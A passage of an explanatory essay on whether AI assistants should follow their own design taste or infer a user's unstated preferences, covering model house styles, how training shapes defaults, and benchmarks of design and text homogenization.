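# Should an AI assistant follow its own taste or infer what its user wants?

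## What does a request leave unsaid?

An AI assistant is a program, built on a language model, that carries out requests written in ordinary language. People use assistants to write essays, make pictures, plan trips and build websites, and they usually describe what they want in a sentence or two. A description that short leaves most features of the result undecided. Should the assistant fill them in using its own sense of what looks and reads well, or try to work out what this particular person would like? Tailors and graphic designers have long faced the same question with their clients. It concerns style and design judgment; requests that would do harm or that rest on a factual mistake raise different problems.

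Suppose the owner of a coffee shop types "make a landing page for my coffee shop" (a landing page is the page where visitors to a site first arrive). The assistant has to choose the colours, typeface, tone, layout and length. The request is *underspecified*, meaning that many different results would satisfy it but the owner would not like them equally. She would love some pages, tolerate most and be embarrassed by a few. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter definition, under which a prompt is underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. That definition is meant for software developers, whose instructions must work for thousands of customers. It is too strict for the coffee shop, because the owner may care a good deal about a shade of brown that isn't an essential requirement.

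Leaving details out of a request is normal and can be reasonable. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) points out that research in linguistics treats underspecification as a common feature of human language. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants a picture of a robot relaxing under a tree. The user may have weak preferences about the kind of tree, the robot's colour and whether it is reading a book, but reasonably decide that none of them is worth typing out. On this account, the model works like a noisy, biased decompression program that expands a short description by guessing everything the user left out.

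An assistant's *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, counts as principals both the users who type requests and the "operators", businesses that build products on the model. If the coffee-shop owner reaches the assistant through a website-building company, that company may have its own wishes about fonts and templates. Usually, though, the user is the principal who matters for questions of taste.

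### Facts, shared standards and personal preferences

The owner has left out information of three quite different sorts, and the assistant should not treat them alike.

Some of what a request leaves unsaid is factual, such as the shop's name, address, opening hours or the price of a flat white. The assistant cannot know these facts unless someone provides them or it can look them up, and good judgment cannot replace them. Inventing opening hours is an error even if the page is pleasant.

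Nearly everyone expects the page to load, the text to be legible and the map link to lead to the map. Few owners would think to mention these standards, and few need to. To measure how well models meet unstated requirements, Yang and colleagues drew up 60 plausible ones for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products). They wrote prompts that each stated half of the requirements for a task, then checked whether the models met the other half anyway. They counted a requirement as guessed if a model met it at least 98% of the time. This happened in 41.1% of cases overall, 70.7% of cases where the requirement concerned format, such as opening with a summary, and 22.9% of cases where it applied only under special conditions, such as a warning about the weather. They think the likely reason is that format requirements are more universal, so training has already built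 them in. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are out of date, and the gap between universal and conditional requirements is the more useful finding.

Requests also leave out personal preferences, such as whether the user wants cream or charcoal, or whether they want jokes. The experiment hardly tests these, because Yang and colleagues chose requirements that many developers would plausibly share. A model can learn from people in general that text should be legible, but not whether a particular user wants jokes, because people disagree about that. The choice between the assistant's taste and the user's therefore arises mainly with personal preferences.

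Askell and colleagues use the term "background desiderata" for both standards and preferences that a response should meet even though the user never mentioned them and might not think of them if asked about her goals. Their example is a programmer who would not want the assistant to switch to another programming language. Grouping the two makes sense as a reminder to look beyond the literal request, though it obscures a practical difference. An assistant can apply a standard without knowing anything about the user, but it can satisfy a preference only if it knows something about her or gets lucky.

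Whether a detail is a fact, a preference or a standard depends on the case. If the owner has already painted her shopfront green and printed two thousand green cups, the palette is partly a matter of fact. When an assistant mistakes a preference for a standard, the error is harder to notice than the reverse. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied how people without programming skills build websites by describing them to a model. In one example, models that were asked for a Japanese website produced a sparse, minimalist layout and justified it as a Japanese preference, although web design in Japan tends to favour pages dense with information. To someone used to sparse pages, white space can seem as much a standard of good design as legible text.

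### Preferences that the user has not formed yet

An *unstated preference* is something a person wants, or would want on seeing it, but did not put in the request. Some of these preferences exist before the request. The owner may have hated curly script lettering since childhood and not thought to mention it. Others form only when she sees a page. She would have approved a large photograph of latte art in advance, but when she sees it on the page, she finds that it makes her shop look like every other shop.

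Park and colleagues describe a traveller who asks for an itinerary in a city she has never visited. Visitors divide roughly into those who like the city's museums and those who like its restaurants, but she cannot say which type she is because she does not know the city. She can still choose between one named museum and one named café, and a model could estimate her other preferences from a few such choices. Similarly, they say that asking someone whether an email should be polite doesn't help, but asking whether it should open with a greeting is easy to answer. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with research questions, which people often ask before they clearly understand what they need to know.

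So a longer request form would solve only part of the problem. The owner could tick a box about script lettering, but not one about latte art until something had made her think about it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) says that questions can draw a user's attention to something she had overlooked, as well as collect answers.

### Four ways to fill the gap

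An assistant faced with the coffee-shop request can use its default, infer what this owner would like, ask her, or show her some options.

A *default* is what a model produces when nothing in the request or the context decides the matter. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, a guide for developers, describes one. The model, since succeeded by Claude Opus 5.5, tends to give web pages a cream background, serif headings with occasional words in italics, and a terracotta or amber accent. Anthropic judges this look suitable for hospitality businesses but a poor fit for financial or medical software, so it would suit the coffee shop. The owner gets the default without any effort, but if she doesn't like it, she has to correct the page or live with it.

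A *taste*, unlike a default, is a disposition to judge some results better than others when no fact or stated requirement settles the matter. A model can have a taste in this sense whether or not it enjoys anything. Its taste can also differ from its default. For example, a model might habitually produce cream pages but rank a dark blue one first when comparing ten finished pages.

An assistant can infer what a person wants from the context, her past choices or knowledge of similar people. The café owner may, for example, have written in Portuguese and attached a menu set in heavy black type. In a simple example from Park and colleagues, a model drawing a picture with a flag in it can reasonably choose the American flag beside the Statue of Liberty and the French one beside the Eiffel Tower. The main appeal of inference is that it spares the user any effort. But a guess based on what most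 people like will serve most people and regularly fail those with unusual tastes. The user may also never learn that the assistant guessed. And if the assistant knows nothing about her beyond the eight words she typed, it can only guess what the average café owner wants, which in practice looks much like using a default.

An assistant can ask the user what she wants instead of guessing, but answering takes her time, and if she had been glad to spell out her preferences, she could have done so in the request. Some questions also use terms she doesn't know ("Do you want a humanist or a geometric sans-serif?"), and others are about preferences she hasn't formed.

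Showing options suits people who know what they like when they see it. Anthropic recommends a prompt that has the model propose four distinct visual directions before building anything, each with a background colour, an accent colour, a typeface and a one-line explanation, and then build only the one the user picks. Shin and colleagues imagine the same approach for a café in São Paulo. Before writing any code, the tool would show mood boards, which are collages that convey a general look. One might have bright, busy patterns, another might draw on the city's architectural history, and a third might be more traditional and idyllic. Comparing options takes the user longer than accepting a finished page. She can also choose only among the options the assistant thought of, and if those are nearly identical, the choice is of little use.

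In practice, assistants combine these approaches. An assistant may ask one question and infer the rest from the answer, or build a default page and offer two alternatives beneath it.

### Why the assistant cannot decline to choose

An assistant with no taste of its own could not make the coffee-shop page just by doing what the user asks, because every finished page has some colour. If the assistant left out all styling, a browser would normally display black text on a white background in its standard typeface. That is also a style, and most owners would take it for a fault. Choosing a palette at random would avoid favouring any one style, but somebody would still have to decide which palettes to include.

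Asking questions leaves the assistant with fewer choices to make, but some remain. If the owner answers "warm, a bit old-fashioned", the assistant must still pick a particular brown, and it has already used its judgment in deciding to ask about mood but not length. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the document that governs how the company's models should behave, OpenAI expects a model to fill in details by itself during long tasks for a user, while taking care over side effects in the real world.

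When neither the user nor the assistant makes a deliberate choice, an incidental detail may determine the result. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* cites an experiment in which models chose between products with matching prices and ratings. Many of the models were strongly susceptible to nudges, features of the presentation that should not have mattered, but the effect disappeared when they had an explicit profile of the user. Shopping differs from page design, but an owner's passing mention of autumn could similarly lead an assistant to make a whole website orange.

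More often, training settles the matter. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing and code. They then train it on examples of requests with good responses, so that it answers a question instead of just continuing the text. Next, people compare outputs and mark the ones they prefer, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns from these comparisons to give any output a single score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this training on preferences as largely a matter of style. Developers now add a further stage in which the model practises on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, but the choice of colour for a coffee shop's website can't be checked this way. Anthropic outlines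 the same broad order for Claude Sonnet 5.5, with training on large datasets followed by substantial further training to make the model an effective assistant.

### Why more capable models make the question harder

A weak model's choices are easy to reject. If the headline runs over the photograph and the buttons are four different purples, the owner sees a mistake and says so. A strong model gives her a coherent page with well-matched colours and sensible spacing, so nothing prompts her to ask whether she would have preferred something else.

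Some evidence suggests that people examine finished-looking work less closely. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude, of which 1,209 produced an artifact such as a document, an app or a piece of code. Users gave more direction in those conversations than in the others, and were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the model's reasoning. The output's polish may explain this, but the researchers also suggest that such tasks may depend less on factual precision, or that users may test the results elsewhere, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. The differences are small and correlational, and they concern checking in general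 rather than taste, so they are consistent with the idea that competent work goes unchallenged but don't establish it.

Shin and colleagues warn of a "good enough" trap, in which a person with little technical confidence receives an authoritative-looking page, finds it too much effort to challenge, and gives up whatever was distinctive about her own idea. Their risk analysis draws on 63 papers, blog posts and forum discussions, along with trials of six website-building tools. It identifies how this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. Park and colleagues view similar behaviour more favourably. Someone who accepts a slightly ill-fitting email because it took ten seconds may have made an excellent trade. Much depends on whether she knew what she was giving up. A business owner has weighed the options if she pictured a tiled, hand-lettered page and settled for a cream one because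 customers were waiting, but not if she never thought of the tiles.

Capability also helps. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, OpenAI's o3-mini, the strongest of three models, guessed 44.7% of unstated requirements, about a fifth more than the weakest. A model that reads context better should also make better guesses about individuals, provided it uses the context to look for their preferences and not just to carry out its own more skilfully.

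The conflict is easiest to see when the owner states her preference. Suppose she wants lime-green typewriter lettering on black. The text is legible, so it violates no shared standard, but the assistant would have chosen something else. *Deference* means doing what she wants anyway. Askell and colleagues describe a similar case in programming, where a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude may voice its concerns, but should respect the user's wishes and attempt the fix she asked for. An explicit instruction makes this fairly straightforward. It is less clear what the assistant should do when the owner has never mentioned lime green and the only sign that she wants it is the menu she attached.

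## What are a model's default tastes, and where do they come from?

If the coffee-shop owner attaches no menu and doesn't say how her page should look, the model's defaults determine the page. Anyone who has seen a few pages by the same model can often predict the result. A *house style* is a recognisable set of defaults that one model repeats across different requests. Developers and designers have described several house styles, but it is much harder to establish why a model has one and not another.

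### From purple gradients to cream

The cream pages of Claude Opus 4.8 are the best documented case. Anthropic gives the background colour as roughly #F4F1EA, an off-white. The headings are in a serif typeface, either Georgia, Fraunces or Playfair. The same look appears in slide decks. Anthropic thinks it suits magazines and portfolios, but not dashboards, programmers' tools or office software.

Telling the model to avoid the look doesn't help much. Anthropic reports that instructions such as "don't use cream" or "make it clean and minimal" tend to move the model to a different fixed palette instead of producing variety. Describing a specific design works better. Anthropic's sample request, for a supplement brand, lists five shades from pale silver-grey to near-black and asks for square, widely spaced lettering and corners rounded by four pixels. The model follows such specifications precisely,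 so it can make other kinds of page.

In October 2025, Claude's pages looked quite different. Rajasekaran (2025), in *Prompting for frontend aesthetics*, advised developers to steer the model away from typefaces such as Inter and Roboto and from purple gradients on white, a look that users called "AI slop". Rajasekaran wrote an instruction for this purpose, telling the model that it tends towards "on distribution" outputs, meaning ones typical of its training data, and that it still tends to converge on common choices such as the typeface Space Grotesk. Banning one favourite had apparently led the model to another, as later happened with cream.

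Rajasekaran also recommended alternative typefaces. The suggestions for an editorial look include Playfair Display and Fraunces, which Anthropic later named as part of Opus 4.8's default. The effort to avoid one house style may have helped create the next, but nobody has shown that it did, and many human designers were already using both typefaces.

The cream style is older than Opus 4.8. Muzli's *Claude Design, One Week In*, a design blog post, describes the same cream, serifs and terracotta in Opus 4.7. Anthropic's guides are vaguer about later models. *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* says the model "may settle into" a consistent visual style on open-ended briefs but names no colours, and *Prompting Claude Opus 5* has no section on design defaults. Anthropic's index, *Prompting best practices*, also covers Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1, but it lists design defaults only for Opus 4.8 and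 Sonnet 5. Newer models may vary their pages more, or Anthropic may have thought other habits needed more explanation. The index still includes the instruction against Inter and purple gradients.

People outside the company have noticed the cream style too. *The AI Aesthetic* (Nielsen, 2026), a web designer's note, mentions beige and cream, orange accents and serif typefaces among the looks that now suggest AI, and links to Kyle Chayka's 2026 article in *The New Yorker* on the AI design aesthetic. By contrast, a writer in *Commonweal* complains of AI-generated flyers with six typefaces, gradients, flames and confetti. These are impressions rather than counts, but they suggest that the default depends on the tool and on what someone is making with it.

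Models also have default writing styles. Anthropic describes Opus 4.8's prose as direct and opinionated, with few emoji and little praise for what the user has said. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* calls that model's default style efficient and direct. Opus 5 gives longer replies than earlier Opus models. Anthropic tells developers who depend on a particular voice to recheck their style instructions with each new model, because its prose may be different.

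### What models pick when no answer is right

A finished page shows a model's default, but to learn its taste, researchers have to offer it alternatives, preferably ones where neither is better. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two numbers, two first names or two invented cities. They used 200 random numbers below 1,000, 200 common names from the US census, and 199 city names made up by the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. They paired each item with two others, showed every pair in both orders, and worded the question 50 ways, making about 20,000 comparisons for each model and type of item.

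For each of 29 features, such as length, alphabetical order and the share of vowels, they then measured how often the item with more of it won. If a feature made no difference, that item would win about half the time. They tested five small models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Qwen, four of them on the city names. In all five, the larger number won between 70% and 79% of the time. Baby names popular in 2020 won 65% to 75% of the time, while those popular in 1960 won 34% to 42%. Names beginning with a vowel also did well. None of the models had any stated reason to prefer Olivia to Linda, so these are tastes in the sense used here.

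The bouba-kiki effect, named in the paper's title, is one of the weaker ones. People tend to match the made-up word "bouba" with a rounded shape and "kiki" with a spiky one. Blumer and colleagues sorted letters into these two groups, and names with a larger share of bouba letters won 53% to 62% of the time. For two of the five models, the lead was small enough to be due to chance.

Other results were artifacts of how the researchers asked. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever name came first 82% of the time. Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash which item it "would put first" overwhelmingly produced the alphabetically earlier name, which is understandable, but simply asking which option it preferred also gave unusual results that nobody could explain. When the researchers pooled all 50 wordings in a separate analysis, the choices were fairly consistent. Only 7% of the comparisons between names contradicted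 the best single ranking, against 17% for numbers. A model's taste in names is therefore real enough to measure, but not reliably with a single question.

Assistants often list options and then recommend one, and Blumer and colleagues found that the two steps affect each other. Gemini had produced its cities in themed runs, such as Springdale, Summerwind, Autumnwood and Winterfell, and 18 consecutive names came from the computer game *The Sims 4*. When the model later compared cities in pairs, it regularly favoured some themes, including mythology, ancient cities and the *Sims* names, and regularly rejected medieval trades and chess. So an assistant that generates twenty names for the coffee shop and recommends the best one applies its taste twice, first in choosing the themes and again in choosing between them, but the owner sees only the recommendation.

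These models were small and the items very short, whereas a web page combines hundreds of choices that affect one another. Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) came somewhat closer to real creative work in *Style over Story*. They wrote 200 possible requirements for a story, 50 each about events, characters, setting and style, and had six models choose 20 for a story they were planning. Across 2,880 trials, the models picked style requirements 1.78 times as often as event requirements, or about seven of the 20 picks for style and four for events. Telling the models to be creative moved some picks from events and characters to setting but left the share for style unchanged. The models only selected requirements, so that writing skill would not affect the result, and the experiment therefore can't show whether their finished stories would emphasize style more than plot.

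### Raters who prefer the familiar

A chat model asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same one each time. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute this partly to the people who compare outputs during training. Psychologists have found that people prefer things they have encountered before, and that they judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to process. If raters share these tendencies, they will often choose the more familiar of two equally good answers, and the reward model will learn to score familiarity as if it were quality.

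*Verbalized Sampling* puts this into a formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the request, y is a response, and r_true is the response's true value to the person. The term π_ref(y | x) is the model's probability of giving that response before it was trained on preferences, which Zhang and colleagues use to measure how typical the response is. The weight α determines how much typicality adds to the score, and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the request.

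Reinforcement learning balances a high reward against a penalty, of strength β, for moving too far from π_ref. The best solution to this trade-off gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). After substituting the reward above, the typicality term becomes another power of π_ref, and the result is

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

The noise cancels because it is the same for every response to a given request. If several responses are equally good, the last factor is also the same for all of them, so their new probabilities are the old ones raised to a power greater than 1 and rescaled to add up to 1.

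Suppose that, before preference training, a model would give a coffee shop a cream palette 50% of the time, a green one 30% and a dark blue one 20%, and that all three are equally good. Suppose also that α is twice β, so the exponent is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their total, 0.160, gives about 78%, 17% and 5%. Preference training has turned a moderate lean towards cream into something close to a default, although no rater thought cream was better than blue.

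The example also suggests why a ban produces so little variety. If "don't use cream" simply removes cream from the list, the model chooses green about 77% of the time and the other remaining palette about 23%, so green becomes the new default. Anthropic describes much the same behaviour, although the formula doesn't show how a model interprets a ban.

The formula exaggerates the model's existing leanings. A rarer style can overtake a common one only if raters really think it is better. In the example, dark blue would overtake cream only if its true quality were higher by more than 2.75β, enough to make up for its lower probability (0.008, against 0.125 for cream).

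Zhang and colleagues tested whether α is above zero using 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. The two responses in each pair answered the same request and had the same score for correctness. Raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful, and the researchers estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. (A base model has been trained only to continue text, not to act as an assistant.) This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but weaker evidence that they do so without good reason, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity and the more typical one may often be clearer. We also can't read the exponent for a real model from these estimates, since the researchers measured likelihood per token (a word or part of a word) and the formula uses the likelihood of the whole response.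 And because the raters judged only text, we can't conclude that people judge web pages the same way.

More ratings would not remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would also reproduce their liking for conventional answers. However, preference training does not seem to erase the alternatives from the model. When Zhang and colleagues asked for several responses with their probabilities, instead of a single response, diversity in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, recovering about two-thirds of the base model's diversity.

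### Favourites that exist before any rating

Another possible cause is earlier training, in which a model learns to predict text. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, compared versions of the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models saved at successive stages of training. They gave each version 100 open-ended requests, collected 50 responses to each, and scored how similar the responses were in meaning. Responses were already very similar after the first stage, in which the model learns from sample requests and answers, with most requests scoring above 0.7 out of a maximum of 1. Later training on preferences, and then on problems with checkable answers, raised the scores only modestly. The requests that drew the most similar responses early on nearly always did so at the end too.

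Much of the narrowing therefore happened before these models had learned from any comparisons. Fortier and colleagues used metaphors to test whether the sample answers had caused it. They trained a base version of Llama 3.1 on 950 general examples, plus 30 that showed how to answer a request for a metaphor. None of the 30 mentioned the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The trained model still had a favourite image for every topic except hope.

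In the next runs, the researchers added one new metaphor per topic to the training set. The added image appeared in 48% to 92% of the model's metaphors when it was the one the model already favoured, but in only 1% to 12% when it was the model's sixth most common image. The model did not pick up images from food at all. After training on an example that compared time to a sandwich, it still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. It did learn an implausible image for time, but only when the training set repeated the example five to seven times.

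The researchers also found favourites in base models without training them further. When they asked Llama to complete a plain sentence about time, it compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same sentence, 87% of the completions compared time to a river. With the same opening, OLMo 3 called time a thief in 85% of cases and Qwen3 did so in 76%. The preference for one answer was apparently already in the base models and appeared once the text looked like an assistant's reply.

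Fortier and colleagues conclude that sameness may arise naturally from training models to predict likely text, and that later stages of training reveal and amplify it. The first claim is less secure than the second. They did not examine the text the base models had learned from, and in a preliminary check, how often an image appeared in such text could not by itself predict whether a model would favour it. The favourites also shifted rather easily, since nature-themed metaphors in the prompt led to more images such as mist, seeds and fog. The sameness could also come from imitation, because recent training text includes many replies written by earlier assistants, and a cheerful opening may lead a base model to copy them. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) can leave a model either less or more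 varied than its target, depending on the model and the data, so learning to predict text does not always make outputs narrower.

The two explanations are mostly compatible. Zhang and colleagues describe how raters strengthen a model's existing leanings, and Fortier and colleagues show that some leanings are strong before the ratings begin. They disagree mainly about how much the raters contribute, which looks small in the models that Fortier and colleagues studied. But people may also prefer familiar answers when they write or select the sample answers for the first stage, in which case the same preference would shape the model before the ratings begin.

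### Defaults that developers choose

Some defaults are deliberate. A developer can put instructions before every request, and the user normally doesn't see them. *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*, an unofficial commentary on Anthropic's design tool, describes fallback rules of this kind: Helvetica type, whites with a saturation below 0.02, and no more than two accent colours. Another set of instructions tells the model to pick a definite tone, such as art deco or brutalist, when there is room to go further. If this account is accurate, somebody at Anthropic decided what the tool should produce when the user gives no direction. That fallback differs from the cream and terracotta house style, so the same company's defaults can vary by product.

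Developers can make similar choices during training by selecting the sample answers or telling raters what good design looks like. Outsiders would find such choices hard to detect. Anthropic's prompting guides describe the cream style and how to avoid it but do not explain how the model acquired it.

The description of that style is well supported, but every explanation for it is still a conjecture. Typicality explains the older look more easily, because Inter and purple gradients were common on the kind of websites that models learn from. Cream with serif headings and terracotta is less obviously typical of web pages, so raters may have genuinely liked it, or developers may have selected it. The change from purple to cream within a few versions of Claude also suggests a cause in the later stages of training, since older websites did not change in the meantime. But this evidence is weak,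 because each new model may learn from a different selection of text.

A direct test would be to give the same coffee-shop request to versions of one model saved after each stage of training. If most pages were already cream after training on sample answers, those answers or the earlier training text would be the likely source. If most pages became cream only after training on people's comparisons of outputs, the raters would be the better explanation. Fortier and colleagues could make a similar comparison for text because they had intermediate versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Only Anthropic could do it for Claude.

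## Do these defaults make results alike?

The coffee-shop owner sees only her own page, so she can't tell whether the bakery across the road got a similar one. *Homogenization* means that results made for different people or purposes become more alike. A model's defaults could cause this in several ways. One model may produce similar results for different users, so that two owners who both use Claude get nearly the same page. Different models may also produce similar results, so that the baker gets a similar page from Gemini. And the work of a whole population may become less varied, even though people edit what they receive and some use no AI at all. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, if twenty models each had a strong, distinct style, each model's pages would look alike, but pages across the web could still vary a good deal.

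A single layout can serve very different businesses. In *The web is losing its personality*, Shadeed had Claude make a landing page for a financial technology company, then reused the design for a coffee roaster and a dry cleaner with new text and colours. When the pages are blurred, a reader can't tell which business each one belongs to. But Shadeed reused the layout deliberately, so the essay doesn't show that Claude would have given all three businesses the same one. Testing that would require giving models different briefs and comparing the results.

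### Fifteen models and 160 briefs

*Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for application screens such as dashboards, tables, forms and settings pages. It used 80 tasks, each written in two versions with the same goal but a different business and different content, for a total of 160 briefs. One brief asks for a mortgage application form for a lender called Hearthline and supplies the borrower's name, her income and the house price. None of the briefs mentions visual style or how to organise the page. Fifteen models from ten companies each produced one design per brief, 2,400 in all, and human designers produced another 160.

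To compare two designs, a program cuts each page into sections, such as a navigation bar or a table, and takes a picture of each. Two image models convert every picture into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that similar pictures get similar lists. Raw embeddings barely distinguish a restyled panel from a reorganised one. The researchers therefore trained an extra step to ignore new text, icons, spacing and colours, and to respond when someone deletes, reorders or regroups the parts. The program then pairs each section with its closest counterpart on the other page, or with nothing if no counterpart is close enough, and gives more weight to large sections that are visible on arrival. It compares the two palettes separately. The final similarity is

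S = 0.9 × S_layout + 0.1 × S_colour

and the researchers report distinctiveness, 1 − S, so higher numbers mean less alike.

They checked the score against human judgments in two ways. Three reviewers saw 100 cases, each with two pairs of designs, and picked the pair whose designs were more alike. In the 80 cases with a clear joint choice, the score matched that choice 82.5% of the time, and any two reviewers agreed about 85% of the time. For another 100 pairs, reviewers judged whether the two designs were distinct or one was a rehash of the other. Given one random pair of each kind, the score has an 85% chance of ranking them correctly. The score is accurate enough for averages over thousands of pairs, but not for judging a single pair.

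*Originality* is the average distinctiveness of designs that models from different companies made for the same brief. *Creative range* is the average distinctiveness of one model's two designs for the two versions of a task. The researchers wrote yes-or-no criteria for every brief and counted how many each design met. For example, any loan amount on the mortgage form must equal the price minus the down payment.

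| | Originality | Creative range | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.646 | 0.472 | 99.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.643 | 0.603 | 97.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.579 | 0.634 | 95.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.557 | 0.574 | 99.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.547 | 0.615 | 96.8% |
| All fifteen models | 0.592 | 0.581 | 93.4% to 99.2% |
| Human designs | 0.764 | 0.902 | 98.0% |

Every model met more than 90% of the criteria, and several met more than the human designers did, so a lack of skill doesn't explain why their designs are so similar. The models can also vary their layouts. When the same model worked on two unrelated tasks, its designs had an average distinctiveness of 0.811. They differed much less when the task stayed the same and only the business changed.

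GPT-6 Astra has the highest originality and the lowest creative range. Originality compares its results with those of other companies' models, while creative range compares its results with each other. If Astra gives a clinic's dashboard and a warehouse's dashboard the same unusual layout, it will score high on originality and low on range. GPT-6.1 Sol has a similar profile. The scoring rule may help both models because it leaves out comparisons within a company, so resemblance among the three OpenAI models in the test doesn't lower their originality. Across all fifteen models, the two measures were essentially unrelated.

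Which measure matters more to a user depends on how many other people use the same model. If model i makes a share s_i of all AI-generated designs, two designs picked at random come from the same model with probability Σ s_i². Rusia and colleagues estimated this probability at 0.10, using figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. They therefore gave creative range only a tenth of the weight when they combined the two measures. But a typical café owner probably uses one of a few popular apps instead of OpenRouter. If half of café owners used one model and half used another, the probability would be 0.5, and the similarity among a model's own designs would matter as much as their similarity to the other model's.

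### What the human scores can show

The human scores are harder to interpret than the models' scores. Each brief had only one human design, which the researchers compared with the fifteen models' designs. The originality figure of 0.764 therefore shows that the models' designs were closer to each other than to a person's. It does not show that two designers would have differed more than two models. Designers who shared habits that no model had would have scored just as well.

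The creative range figure of 0.902 has a different weakness, which is that it may compare one model with two people. Several designers contributed, and *Design Creativity Bench* does not report whether the same person made both designs in a pair. Rusia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much a designer repeats herself. The designers also adapted examples from public design libraries, while the models had only the brief. Starting from two different examples will probably lead to two different layouts. The human pairs were even more distinct than a model's designs for unrelated tasks, which suggests that something besides the change of business, such as a new example or a new designer, made them differ.

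All the authors work for Kombai, which sells AI tools for interface design and so has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models are repetitive. That is a good reason for independent replication, though it doesn't account for the results. They also used the models' default sampling settings and didn't ask for variety, so the results describe the models' default behaviour rather than the most variety they can produce. Colour counts for only a tenth of the score and the designs were application screens, so we can't use the benchmark to determine whether cream landing pages are spreading. The gap between 0.581 for a change of business and 0.811 for a change of task is more reliable than the comparison with people, because it involves only the models.

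### How alike are the texts?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of sameness in text. The researchers took 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations, such as writing a motto for a self-help page, and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They analysed 25 models in detail, using text embeddings to measure similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to describe a line of iPhone cases, and two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word.

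Whether 0.8 is high depends on how similar ordinary answers to the same request are. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to one request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original data, about 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a setting meant to add variety. So an effect remains, but it is much smaller than the first comparison suggested. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* accepts that answers to unrelated requests are not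 a matched baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label what each answer compared time to, a method that doesn't use embeddings. Of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river, as did 90.2% of 2,150 answers from 43 of the models in the original study. Jiang and colleagues had described a second, smaller cluster of answers about weaving, but only 3.3% of the 2,150 answers used that image. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore reject the two-cluster description but confirm that one image dominates across many models. They also found that time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

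However, people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team has human answers as a baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some from paid online workers but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave 16 models the first 500 words of texts by people and compared what the models wrote next with the real continuations. In English, most models' continuations differed from the originals in the same ways, such as being more informational, less conversational and less reliant on the reader knowing the situation. Some models imitated the original style closely, so this drift is not inevitable. The models are now old, but the result shows that different models can shift many styles in the same direction even when they have a sample to follow.

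### What happens when people write with help

These studies examine what models produce on their own, but people can reject or rewrite that output. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) had 644 people write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. One group wrote alone. Another first received five metaphors from GPT-4o, which they could use, change or ignore. A third wrote their own metaphors, then received suggestions for explaining them. The researchers measured how close each metaphor was to the average of the others on the same topic, so a higher number means the metaphors were more alike.

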